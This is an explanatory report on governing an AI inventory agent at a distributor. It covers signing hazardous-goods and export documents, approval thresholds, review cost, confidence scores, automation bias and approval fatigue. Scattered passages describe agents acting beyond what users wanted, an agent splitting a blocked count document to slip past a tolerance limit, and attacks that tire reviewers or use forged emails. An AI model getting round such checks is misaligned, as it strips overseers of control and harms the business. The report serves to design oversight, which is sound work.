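eCFR's *Shipping Papers*, the online text of the federal rules as of 20 July 2026, requires a signature from a principal, officer, partner or employee of the shipper, or from the shipper's agent. An agent in this older legal sense is a person or company acting for someone else. The signer can use a pen, a typewriter or "other mechanical means". For rail shipments, it is enough to enter the person's name in the designated computer field.

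Software can therefore print the certification and the signature, but a person must still take responsibility for them. In *Interpretation Response #22-0037* (2022), the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates these shipments, told a gas supplier that its employee could sign for customers who lacked the training to send cylinders back. The employee could do this without visiting, after checking photographs of the package. But the signer must have the required training, and certifies that the whole consignment complies with the rules, no matter who prepared it.

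The distributor's agent could collect the photographs and fill in the form for a trained employee to review. Neither the rule nor the letter covers an AI agent that decides by itself to add an employee's name. The safer reading is that an agent may not do so, because no trained person would have certified the shipment.

A routine edit can also make a signature necessary. Under the rules in the eCFR, a company generally doesn't have to certify hazardous goods that it carries itself by road, unless another carrier will take over. If the agent moves a load of solvent from the distributor's own truck to an outside carrier, somebody may have to certify it. Sending the load by air requires a further declaration and a second copy of the certification. The policy check should send any change of carrier for hazardous goods to a trained employee, however little the change costs.

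Printing the certification on all shipping papers would be a bad way to avoid the problem, because PHMSA (2025) warned that the wording could delay a non-hazardous shipment. Hazardous waste has its own form, a manifest, which needs either a handwritten signature or an electronic one that meets federal environmental rules. An agent that marks damaged solvent as scrap may therefore start a process it can't finish alone.

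The rules increasingly allow electronic documents without changing who certifies a shipment. *PHMSA finalizes HM-268 series of rules* (Atkinson, 2026) lists 16 rules that the regulator published in August, most of which took effect on 3 September. It lists no change to the shipper's certification. One rule allows electronic emergency information and, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, another lets road and sea carriers keep their registration documents electronically.

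### Filing export data

Exporters generally have to file data with the US government when a shipment contains more than $2,500 worth of goods under a single commodity code. Goods that need an export licence require a filing whatever their value. eCFR's *General Requirements*, as of 6 August 2026, requires the filer to be either the US party that benefits most from the sale, which would usually be the distributor, or an authorised agent. The rules define an authorised agent as an individual or legal entity with written authority to file, so an AI agent, which is neither, can't be the filer.

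An exporter can still use software to send the data, including software from a certified vendor. But the certification test covers only whether a system can transmit data to the government and receive its replies, so passing it is not evidence that an AI agent enters the right value or destination.

The filer is responsible for accuracy unless it can show that it reasonably relied on its own knowledge and on information from "other responsible persons". The rules define a person as a human being, a company or another legal entity. A distributor that copied an AI agent's figures without checking them might therefore struggle to use this defence, although the text doesn't address the case directly.

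Small edits can also trigger an export filing. Suppose a foreign customer places two orders for the same part, each worth $2,000. If they ship on separate days, neither needs a filing on value alone. If an agent combines them on one truck to save freight, the $4,000 shipment generally does need one. Carriers can't load goods without proof of filing or a valid exemption, and goods going by sea ordinarily need that proof 24 hours before loading. If an agent releases an export order at the last minute, the ship may not be able to take it.

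The Census Bureau (2026) simplified these rules in March without changing the substantive obligations. The August text, which includes further amendments from May and June, still requires the filer to be a person or legal entity.

### Who answers for a change nobody approved individually

Under standing approval, the agent can post a wrong change that no person has seen. A customer whose parts went to the wrong city will normally expect the distributor to fix the mistake, since the agent has no money or legal standing of its own. Regulators may have more than one company to pursue. In the gas supplier's case, PHMSA said either the supplier or its customer could be responsible for a violation, depending on the facts.

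Neither set of shipping rules settles who should be accountable inside the company. Suppose the agent writes off 22 parts for $990, and a worker later finds them in the next aisle. The finance manager who granted the standing approval is a better person to hold accountable than the shift supervisor, who is easy to blame but never saw the change and couldn't have stopped it. If the manager knew that about 18 small changes a day would be wrong, she accepted errors like this one in advance and should answer for whether that was sensible.

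The person who signs off on a change shouldn't answer for everything that goes wrong with it. If wrong changes rise to 40 a day and the agent's owner does nothing for a week, the owner is responsible for letting the agent continue. If the error began with a new prompt that nobody tested, the people who approved the prompt have to explain why they approved it untested. A worker who deliberately gave the agent a false count is responsible for that count, even though the agent posted it.

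Dividing responsibility this way could let everyone blame someone else. A written standing approval reduces that risk if it names one person who must be the first to explain any wrong change, whoever caused it. The agent's owner is the natural choice, provided she can suspend the agent without asking permission. COSO pairs accountability with authority for much the same reason, and says companies should set clear consequences for negligent oversight.

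The export rules are a useful model for the document. Under the eCFR, a written authorisation to file should specify the parties' responsibilities "with particularity". For the distributor's agent, that means naming the records it may change, the limits, the error rate the company will tolerate, and the person who granted the permission. "The agent may manage inventory" would leave all of these points open to dispute after something went wrong.

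### When there are too few people

A much smaller distributor with an owner, a warehouse worker and a bookkeeper who comes in two days a week doesn't have enough different people to fill the six-change table. COSO says a company's AI governance should suit its size and complexity, but it doesn't set out a version for a firm with three staff.

Using the agent as the missing second person can help catch honest mistakes, since the owner may notice a wrong quantity in a write-off that it proposes. It offers little protection against fraud if the same person instructs the agent and approves the results. Fraud by the owner matters even when the money is hers, because lenders, business partners and tax authorities also rely on the records.

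The most valuable split to keep is between handling goods and removing them from the records. The warehouse worker can count and pack while the owner approves write-offs. The bookkeeper, who never handles stock, can recount a few expensive parts each month and compare them with the records. This recount is a compensating control, so it will find some losses only after they have happened.

People outside the firm can provide checks that its own staff can't. The order system could send a notice of every address change to the customer's previous contact details, so that the real customer can object before the order ships. An outside IT contractor could hold the administrator password and change the agent's limits only on the owner's written request, with a copy to the bookkeeper. The contractor won't know whether a new limit is wise, but this arrangement prevents the owner from raising it alone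 to clear a backlog.

A small firm can also restrict the agent to drafting write-offs, address changes and shipment releases, and to posting changes that are easy to reverse, such as transferring parts between bins. If there are too many drafts for the owner to read properly, the firm isn't ready to use the agent for that work.

The firm can pay others to handle the sign-offs that the law requires. A trained third party can certify hazardous goods, as the gas supplier did for its customers, and a freight forwarder can file export data under a written authorisation. The forwarder still depends on the firm for accurate information, so someone at the firm has to check the AI agent's figures before sending them.

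## How approval thresholds are set

An approval threshold determines which of the agent's changes a checker sees. The distributor's $1,000 limit sends 80 changes a day for approval and lets the other 920 take effect immediately. A company can also base a threshold on the percentage change from the recorded value, the running total of several changes, how easily someone can undo the change, the type of goods, the buyer, or the agent's stated confidence.

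### Value and percentage limits

ERP systems already apply limits to the results of stock counts. Oracle's *How Cycle Count Approval Tolerances Are Calculated* gives an example of an item that costs $10 and has 100 units on record. A surplus needs approval if it is more than 5% or $200, and a shortage does if it is more than 10% or $250. A count of 106 needs approval because it is 6% over, although the difference is worth only $60. A count of 73 exceeds both shortage limits.

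Value and percentage limits miss different errors. If the distributor has 10,000 parts on record at $45 each and the agent removes 400, the change is 4% of the stock but is worth $18,000. In a bin of three parts, one missing part is a 33% shortage worth $45. A 10% limit alone would pass the first change and send the second to a checker. But a value limit would miss the error if the agent misread 1,000 screws as 100, because 900 screws at two cents each are worth $18. The distributor might then run out of screws or buy ones it already has.

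Oracle lets a company set separate limits for an item or a class of items. Wilhelmsen's *Register Counting Difference Limits*, a guide to the ERP system IFS, describes a simpler setup where the same limits apply to every part at a site. This is easier to maintain, but a bin of screws has the same limits as a shelf of motors.

A change that exceeds a limit can trigger a recount before it goes to a checker. According to Oracle's *Count Adjustments and Approvals*, the company's software can order recounts automatically and hold the count for approval only after a set number of them. This is an easy way to get better evidence, provided a person counts the shelf again. If the agent "recounts" by rereading the same count sheet, it will probably repeat its mistake.

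A company may also have no limit where it thinks it has one. An older release of Oracle's inventory software applies no limit if nobody enters a tolerance. In SAP's cloud software, new sites have come without a ready-made tolerance group since release 2408, and copying a site doesn't copy its tolerance group. According to an answer in *Physical Inventory*, a thread on SAP's community site, the software doesn't check users without a tolerance group. A forum answer is weak evidence, but the distributor can test the claim on a copy of the system.

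Default settings can have the same effect. Oracle's warehouse system posts count adjustments immediately unless approval is switched on for both the facility and the company, according to Oracle's *Cycle Count Inventory Updates*. Malyh describes a setting in SAP's warehouse software that posts count differences automatically after a set number of days. A company that uses this setting should make sure it doesn't treat an unanswered request as an approval.

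For goods receipts, SAP's *Set Tolerance Limits* describes one setting that blocks the posting and another that only warns the user. An agent could continue past a warning that a clerk might stop to read, so an agent's limits should block the change.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that 40 bins are each missing 20 parts and proposes 40 write-offs of $900. Each is under the $1,000 limit, so all 40 post without approval, and together they write off $36,000 of stock. The ERP system may require a separate entry for each bin, so this can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the limit. In the worst case, if all 920 unreviewed changes were worth $1,000, the limit would let through $920,000 in a day.

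A cumulative limit applies to the total of related changes. SAP's *Define Tolerances for Physical Inventory Differences* describes one that covers a single count document, along with a limit for each item. A user can't post an item that exceeds the item limit, or any of the document if it exceeds the document limit.

SAP's support note *Tolerance threshold impacted with negative book quantity with a positive value* gives an example of a document limit. The limits are €10,000 per item and €100,000 per document. The software blocks a document with 12 items, none above €10,000, because they total €101,750. That total includes a €6,000 shortage, which the software adds to the surpluses instead of subtracting. Subtracting it would have given €89,750, and the document would have passed. Adding is safer for an approval limit, because a surplus of one part doesn't help a customer who ordered another.

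The note suggests a recount, a higher limit, or moving an item into a new document. Moving a €10,000 item would leave €91,750 in the original, so both documents would pass and the company would post the same differences the limit had blocked. This may be reasonable if an administrator has already checked the count, but an agent told to fix the error message might follow the note and split the document without anyone checking the count.

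The distributor could limit write-offs of any one part to $5,000 in 24 hours without approval. If the agent made six write-offs of $900 within that time, the first five would pass and the sixth would go to a checker, who should see all six. The 24 hours should be counted back from each new write-off, because if the total reset at midnight, the agent could write off $4,500 just before midnight and another $4,500 just after.

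The total for a part also has to include every agent and every kind of transaction that can remove it, such as scrapping. Even then, a limit per part would miss 40 write-offs of 40 different parts. A daily limit on all of the agent's write-offs would catch those, but it has to be high enough for a busy day's legitimate work, so it leaves more room for errors on a quiet day.

### Why audit materiality is too coarse

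Materiality, the threshold for errors that matter in published accounts, can be too high to use as the agent's approval limit. If a distributor's auditors would consider a $500,000 misstatement material and the company used that figure as the limit, the agent could write off $499,000 of stock without approval.

Smaller errors can also add up to a material amount. If the agent makes 18 wrong changes a day below the approval threshold, and each overstates expenses by $900, the total passes $500,000 in 31 days. Materiality also doesn't measure much of the harm an agent can do in a warehouse. Sending a pallet to the wrong city, for example, may have no lasting effect on the annual accounts.

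COSO tells companies to evaluate the materiality of automated transactions when they assess risk. That makes sense for the agent's work as a whole. The finance manager could start from $500,000, decide how much of that the agent's undetected errors may account for in a year, and set the cumulative limits from that amount. The limit on a single change would then be far lower.

### Reversibility, goods and customers

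How easily someone can undo a change often depends on when the agent makes it. A distributor could let the agent change delivery addresses in the morning, when there is time to correct a mistake, and require approval during the last two hours before the truck leaves.

An error can be undone only after somebody notices it, which is a weakness of approval thresholds based on reversibility. A planner can restore a reorder point from 50 to 500 in seconds, but she may not know it is wrong until the part runs out. A company should treat a change as reversible only if another check is likely to find a mistake in time to correct it.

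Some goods and customers justify a check whatever the order's value. Shipping rules may require a trained or authorised person for hazardous goods and exports. The distributor might also require a check for parts that thieves often target, first orders from new customers, and parts that a customer can't work without. If a factory can't run its production line without a $30 seal, sending the seal to the wrong address might cost the factory thousands of dollars.

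This kind of threshold depends on accurate labels. If somebody records a drum of solvent as ordinary cleaning supplies, the policy check won't flag it as hazardous. An agent that can edit labels could also remove an item from the check by accident, so label changes need approval too.

### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing all 1,000 of the agent's daily changes at $3 each would cost the distributor $3,000 a day. A calculation can show which reviews are worth the money. Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, d the share of wrong changes that review catches, L the loss if a wrong change takes effect, and c the cost of one review.

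Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L from the errors the checker misses. The review is worthwhile if

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The distributor's agent is wrong 2% of the time. Suppose a review takes five minutes of a checker's time at $36 an hour, or $3, and catches 70% of errors. Reviewing a change is then worthwhile if an error would cost the company more than $3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about $214. If a wrong change costs 20% of the change's value, because somebody usually corrects part of the damage, the threshold should be about $1,070, close to the distributor's $1,000.

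The answer changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Type of review or change | p | d | c | Review pays above this loss | Value of the change, if the loss is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor's usual review | 2% | 70% | $3 | $214 | $1,070 |
| Checker shares the agent's blind spot on half the errors | 2% | 35% | $3 | $429 | $2,140 |
| Poor review | 2% | 20% | $3 | $750 | $3,750 |
| Visit to the shelf | 2% | 90% | $12 | $667 | $3,330 |
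| Usual review of an error-prone type of change | 8% | 70% | $3 | $54 | $270 |

In the table, a worse review leads to a higher threshold because a careless review often isn't worth its $3 cost. The larger changes are no safer without it, so the company should improve the review or find another control. For the $9,000 write-off, where the loss would be $1,800, the poor review saves an average of $4.20 after its cost. Sending someone to check the shelf costs $12 but saves an average of $20.40 after its cost.

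The calculation uses the loss, not the price, so it also works for changes that have no price. The mistyped reorder point leaves a part out of stock for almost nine days, causing about 350 missed sales. At a profit of $10 per sale, the loss is about $3,500. A review that catches 70% of such errors is worth $49 on average and costs $3.

A company will have to estimate most of these numbers. Because p and L vary widely between types of change, it should estimate them separately for transfers, write-offs, address changes and other types. How much a human review catches (d) is also uncertain and depends on what the review includes.

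*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* proposes a similar rule.

This 2026 theoretical paper compares expected benefit and harm with the cost of a qualified review. It also adds a separate test of authority, so a favourable calculation alone is not enough.

### Delay, rare losses and other omissions

The rule leaves out the cost of delay, although a review also holds up the 98% of changes that are correct. If waiting costs an average of $20 per shipment in missed trucks and late deliveries, a review costs $23 in total and is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $1,640. The distributor could include the delay cost for shipments and leave it out for write-offs that can wait until the evening. Checkers also reject some correct changes, which adds to the cost.

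The rule also treats each review separately, but reviewers have limited time and may become less attentive as the queue grows. Lowering the threshold could therefore cause them to miss a larger share of errors in all changes, including large ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), another theoretical paper, accounts for reviewers' limited capacity by capping the share of work that goes to review. If no threshold meets the cap and the other requirements, the system doesn't qualify to work without full review.

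Averages can also hide rare, very large losses. Suppose one wrong address change in 1,000 loses a customer worth $100,000, and the others cost nothing. The average loss is $100, so a $3 review saves only $1.40 on average and the rule would not require it. A large company might accept that, but a small one might not survive losing the customer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the AI company Scale AI for deciding how much review an agent needs, allows for a separate cap on severe losses. The distributor could do something similar by requiring approval for every address change on its ten largest accounts.

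The 2% error rate assumes that nobody is trying to exploit the limit. A thief who knows about the $1,000 threshold will ask for $990 write-offs, and nearly all of his requests will be wrong. Checking a random sample of small changes makes this riskier, because he can't tell which ones a person will examine.

### Can the agent's confidence decide what needs review?

COSO's auto-posting example depends on a validated confidence threshold, but COSO doesn't specify the threshold's value or how to produce the confidence score. The easiest method is to prompt the agent to rate its own confidence.

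A useful score has to be calibrated, meaning about 90% of the changes scored at 90% are correct. It also has to discriminate, meaning wrong changes tend to get lower scores than correct ones. If the distributor's agent scored all 1,000 of its changes at 98%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 980 of the changes are correct, but a reviewer couldn't use them to find the 20 wrong ones.

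In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) asked a small model to score its own answers to more than 10,000 questions. The scores were fairly well calibrated, but they took only eight distinct values and were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accepting only answers scored above 50% raised accuracy from 80% to 82%.

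A separate scorer, trained on the model's internal state, did much better. At the same 50% threshold, 95% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 76% of all the correct answers. Companies that use a model through a vendor's service usually can't see its internal state. For them, Alves and Vermeersch trained scorers that read only the text, which were less accurate but still better than asking the model. About 98% of the questions involved finding an answer in a passage, and the trained scorer transferred only modestly to other sets of questions. A company would therefore need to train and test a scorer on its own records.

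Agents that carry out longer tasks tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks. After looking at the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded 22% of the time. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the scores of good and bad work about equally, so it would not have helped anyone choose what to review.

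These models are no longer the newest, but later tests also found overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) reports that every model tested overestimated its chance of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

A company can correct an agent's overconfidence only if the agent's scores rank changes roughly by how likely they are to be correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before being read as probabilities. For example, if changes scored at 95% turn out to be correct 80% of the time, the policy check can treat 95% as 80%.

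Chatrath and colleagues provide the evidence closest to an approval decision. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of medical records and used each agent's stated confidence to decide which results a person should review. Given one correct and one wrong result, the correct one had the higher confidence score between 56% and 71% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% by chance.

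Even this weak signal affected how many cases people had to review. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's, assuming reviewers resolved 90% of their cases correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirements sent every case to a person.

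Training may improve an agent's confidence scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for confidence that matched its results produced a usable early warning of failure without making it worse at its tasks. The agent learned to predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The tests used fairly small models in text-based simulations. A warehouse agent trained this way might learn that it is bad at split orders, which would help a company decide what type of work to send to people.

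On this evidence, the distributor should send a small change to a checker if the agent's confidence score is low, and should have every large change checked whatever the score. Confidence scores are also a poor defence against manipulation, because an agent may give a high score to a new address taken from a forged email.

### Raising and lowering a limit

COSO uses the term "threshold creep" for limits that gradually rise until the company automates too much. Each increase can look harmless. If the distributor raises its $1,000 limit by 25% every quarter because the approval queue is too long, the limit reaches about $2,440 after a year. Software support can encourage this. When a count difference exceeds the limit in SAP's cloud warehouse software, the resolution in the support note is to increase the limit.

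A good track record is a better reason to raise a limit, but establishing one takes a lot of evidence. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has a 36% chance of making 50 changes in a row without an error. That chance falls to about 5% for 150 changes. The changes also have to resemble the ones the company wants to stop reviewing, because thousands of correct $50 transfers are weak evidence that the agent will handle $2,000 write-offs correctly.

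Two recent studies show how a result can look good without being conclusive. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system that sorts company filings for audit review. The system handled 258 of 310 filings automatically with an error rate of 1.94%, but the evidence was too weak to pass the researchers' statistical test, so they issued no certificate. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% against the 76% target with very little human review, but it did not qualify because the lower end of its confidence range was 72.5%.

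The distributor's records may also make the agent look better than it is. If checkers catch 70% of errors, an agent with a 2% error rate will appear to be wrong only 1.4% of the time. Before raising the limit, the distributor should recheck a random sample of the agent's changes more thoroughly, for instance by having someone count the stock on the shelf.

The company should also choose the new limit using one set of past changes and test it on another. If the limit fails and the company keeps adjusting it until it passes, the second set is no longer an independent test. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore rules out relaxing a threshold after seeing the test errors. Chatrath and colleagues found that when they left a margin by choosing thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points on the first set, 95% qualified on the second,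 compared with 46% without the margin.

A track record applies only to the agent and setup that produced it. Chatrath and colleagues say that a material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases requires new runs and a new qualification. If only the cost of review changes, the company can recalculate the break-even value from existing results. For the distributor, an increase in that cost from $3 to $4 would raise the break-even value from about $1,070 to about $1,430.

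After raising a limit, the company has to keep watching the agent's results. COSO's suggested measures include how often people reverse or override the agent's changes. If the distributor averages 18 wrong small changes a day and the errors are independent, chance alone would produce between about 10 and 27 on most days. A single day with 22 errors is no reason to lower the limit, but a week of such days might be. The company will see only the errors that somebody finds, so it should examine a sample of similar size each week.

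Lowering a limit should be much easier than raising it. The agent's owner or the finance manager should be able to lower it immediately, because the main risk is a longer approval queue. Raising it needs the signatures of the managers who granted the standing approval. Neither the agent's account nor the people waiting for approvals should be able to edit the limit. COSO lists a threshold register among the records to keep. The distributor's register could show each limit and, for every change, the date, the reason, the supporting evidence and who signed.

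Whoever edits the setting should find out what else uses it. In an older SAP release, the tolerances entered under a user's name also apply to invoice checking and financial accounting, and SAP warns administrators not to delete entries without consulting those departments. A warehouse administrator who raises the agent's limit for count differences could therefore change what the same account may do with a supplier's invoice.

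## What human review has to include, before and after a change

The calculation of when a review pays for itself assumed that the checker catches 70% of errors. A supervisor who clicks "approve" on every proposal catches none, but the approval system records her approvals the same way as those of a supervisor who checked the shelf.

Suppose the agent proposes to write off 200 parts worth $9,000 and explains, "Bin empty, count confirmed." To review this properly, the supervisor needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the original count sheet or a second count. She also needs time to examine it, and enough knowledge of the warehouse to remember that staff often put overflow stock in the next aisle.

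The reviewer must also have the power to refuse a change. A shipping manager who has to explain every late truck, but never a misdirected one, will tend to approve address changes she doubts. The agent might also redraft a refused proposal and send it to another reviewer, so the approval system should show each new reviewer any earlier refusals.

The company needs a record of what the reviewer checked. A reviewer can tick a box labelled "I have seen the count sheet" without opening the sheet. If the reviewer has to type in the quantity from the sheet, the entry is some evidence that they opened it, and the software can stop the change if the figure doesn't match.

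### What auditors expect of a review

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, described what makes a review effective in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). The alert covers management review controls, in which a manager compares recorded figures with those she expected and investigates significant differences. According to the alert, checking that someone signed off the review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control works.

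The alert lists six factors that affect a review's precision, meaning how well it can catch errors that matter. The table applies them to a weekly review of the agent's write-offs.

| Factor | Less precise | More precise |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Explain why write-offs rose | Find write-offs that were wrong |
| Level of detail | One total for the company | Totals by part and warehouse |
| Consistency | When the manager has time | Every Monday |
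| Link to the possible error | Check that the unit costs are right | Check that the parts are really gone |
| Predictability of the expected figure | A guess based on last year | A forecast based on recent counts |
| Difference that triggers an investigation | $400,000 | $1,000 |

The level of detail matters when people review stock records. If the agent records $9,000 of parts in the wrong warehouse, one site has too much on its books and the other too little. The company's total doesn't change, so a manager who looks only at the total won't see the error.

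The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider whether the reviewer has the necessary competence and authority, whether she reviews often enough, and where her information comes from. If the agent prepares the weekly list and leaves out some write-offs, she can check every line carefully and still miss them. The distributor could guard against this by comparing the number and total value of the list's entries with those in the ERP system's own log.

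An auditor may test such a review by repeating the manager's analysis for a few past weeks and comparing the results with hers. The distributor can also run this test itself. The alert concerns published accounts, so it doesn't cover misdirected pallets, but a company could test its review of address changes the same way.

### Relying on the agent or repeating its work

For controls over financial reporting, COSO considers a company to be relying on AI when management uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the system's output. The company isn't relying on the AI if the person responsible for the control repeats the matching, for all items or a sample, and documents the review.

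By this definition, the distributor relies on its agent if the supervisor approves the write-off after reading the agent's summary of the count sheet. If she opens the sheet and works out the difference herself, she has re-performed the work. But she may still be relying on AI if another model transcribed the sheet from a worker's handwriting, so she should look at the handwritten original.

When a company relies on AI output, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for other controls over financial reporting. The company has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep the evidence. COSO accepts less evidence when people repeat the AI's work.

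The distinction is less clear when people redo only a sample of the agent's work. If the supervisor rechecks 10 of 80 write-offs, the company still depends on the agent for the other 70. The risk depends on how she chose the 10 and how carefully she checked them.

### Experiments on automation bias

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems that the software didn't flag. A checker at the distributor might approve a wrong write-off because the agent recommended it, or fail to notice that a routine change of carrier involves a drum of solvent.

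In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent, and recorded where the participants looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt. The agent produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed.

Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Most of the distributor's errors would probably be hidden too, like the rule-breaking entries that Odoo accepted.

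A better screen alone may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In the first, employees of a large technology company used the agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

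The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the increase in misplaced confidence is a reason to test a new approval screen before relying on it.

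Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. A warehouse supervisor who will have to explain missing stock is closer to the experts than to the online workers.

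Even experts sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so automation bias affected about 7% of assessments. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

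The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Results from programming or pathology therefore can't replace measuring the distributor's own checkers.

### How often people approve agents' requests

The best data on approvals come from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code asks users for permission before it takes certain actions, such as running a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

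A reviewer who reads every proposal carefully can still have a high approval rate. If 2% of the distributor's proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. To judge how well a reviewer is checking, the company has to know how many of the wrong proposals she stops.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command.

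The distributor's checkers might do much better. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated checker. But if the distributor's checkers also caught only 13.6% of errors, a $3 review would pay for itself only when an error would cost more than about $1,100, up from $214.

The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. The checker did less well on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a company's live stock records arguably deserve the same care.

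Many users avoid approval prompts. About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approvals, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

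*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that skipped or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision (some cases involved both). Because the researchers started from reports of problems, these figures don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

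### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a reviewer's loss of attention after too many approval requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the people who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

In August 2026, NIST warned that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of what it calls consent fatigue. It compared this to attacks in which an attacker with a stolen password keeps sending login requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve". An agent that asks for approval too often can get people into the habit of approving requests even when no attacker is involved.

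Someone could also tire reviewers on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A thief who wanted to redirect one pallet might first send the distributor 60 harmless address changes on a Friday afternoon. If the queue grows far beyond its usual length, the approval system should hold the changes and alert a manager rather than let a tired checker clear them.

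Hiring a few more people won't solve the distributor's problem. At three minutes each, checking all 1,000 daily changes would take 50 hours a day, while checking only the 80 above the $1,000 limit would take four. At the five minutes assumed in the cost calculation, those totals rise to about 83 hours and just under seven. If all 80 changes needed a 20-minute visit to the shelf, checking them would take almost 27 hours.

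Three minutes is also short for what the checker has to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task, keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, and anticipate unintended results. A supervisor who returns to the queue after loading a truck may need most of her three minutes to remember what the agent was doing.

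A checker who approved requests for four hours in one sitting would also have to review 80 in a row. The distributor could instead have two checkers each review 20 in the morning and 20 in the afternoon. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a hypothetical system that sends five requests a day with one that sends 500. A harmful request late in the 500 is much more likely to be approved.

Some agent products already reserve human attention for certain actions. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The distributor could require confirmation for large write-offs, have someone watch the first shipments after a software change, and bar the agent from certifying hazardous goods.

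### Approving a plan in advance

Approving a whole plan at once also reduces the number of requests. NIST points to approved "flight plans", which AI providers are developing, as a way to reduce consent fatigue. A person reviews the agent's planned steps, sets limits, and lets it carry them out without asking about each one.

Suppose the distributor wants to empty an aisle, which takes 60 transfers worth more than $1,000 each. Reviewing them separately at three minutes each would take three hours. The checker could instead review one plan that lists the parts, quantities, old bins and new bins, forbids any other type of change, and expires at 18:00. That might take 20 minutes, and the executor would then compare each transfer with the plan before posting it.

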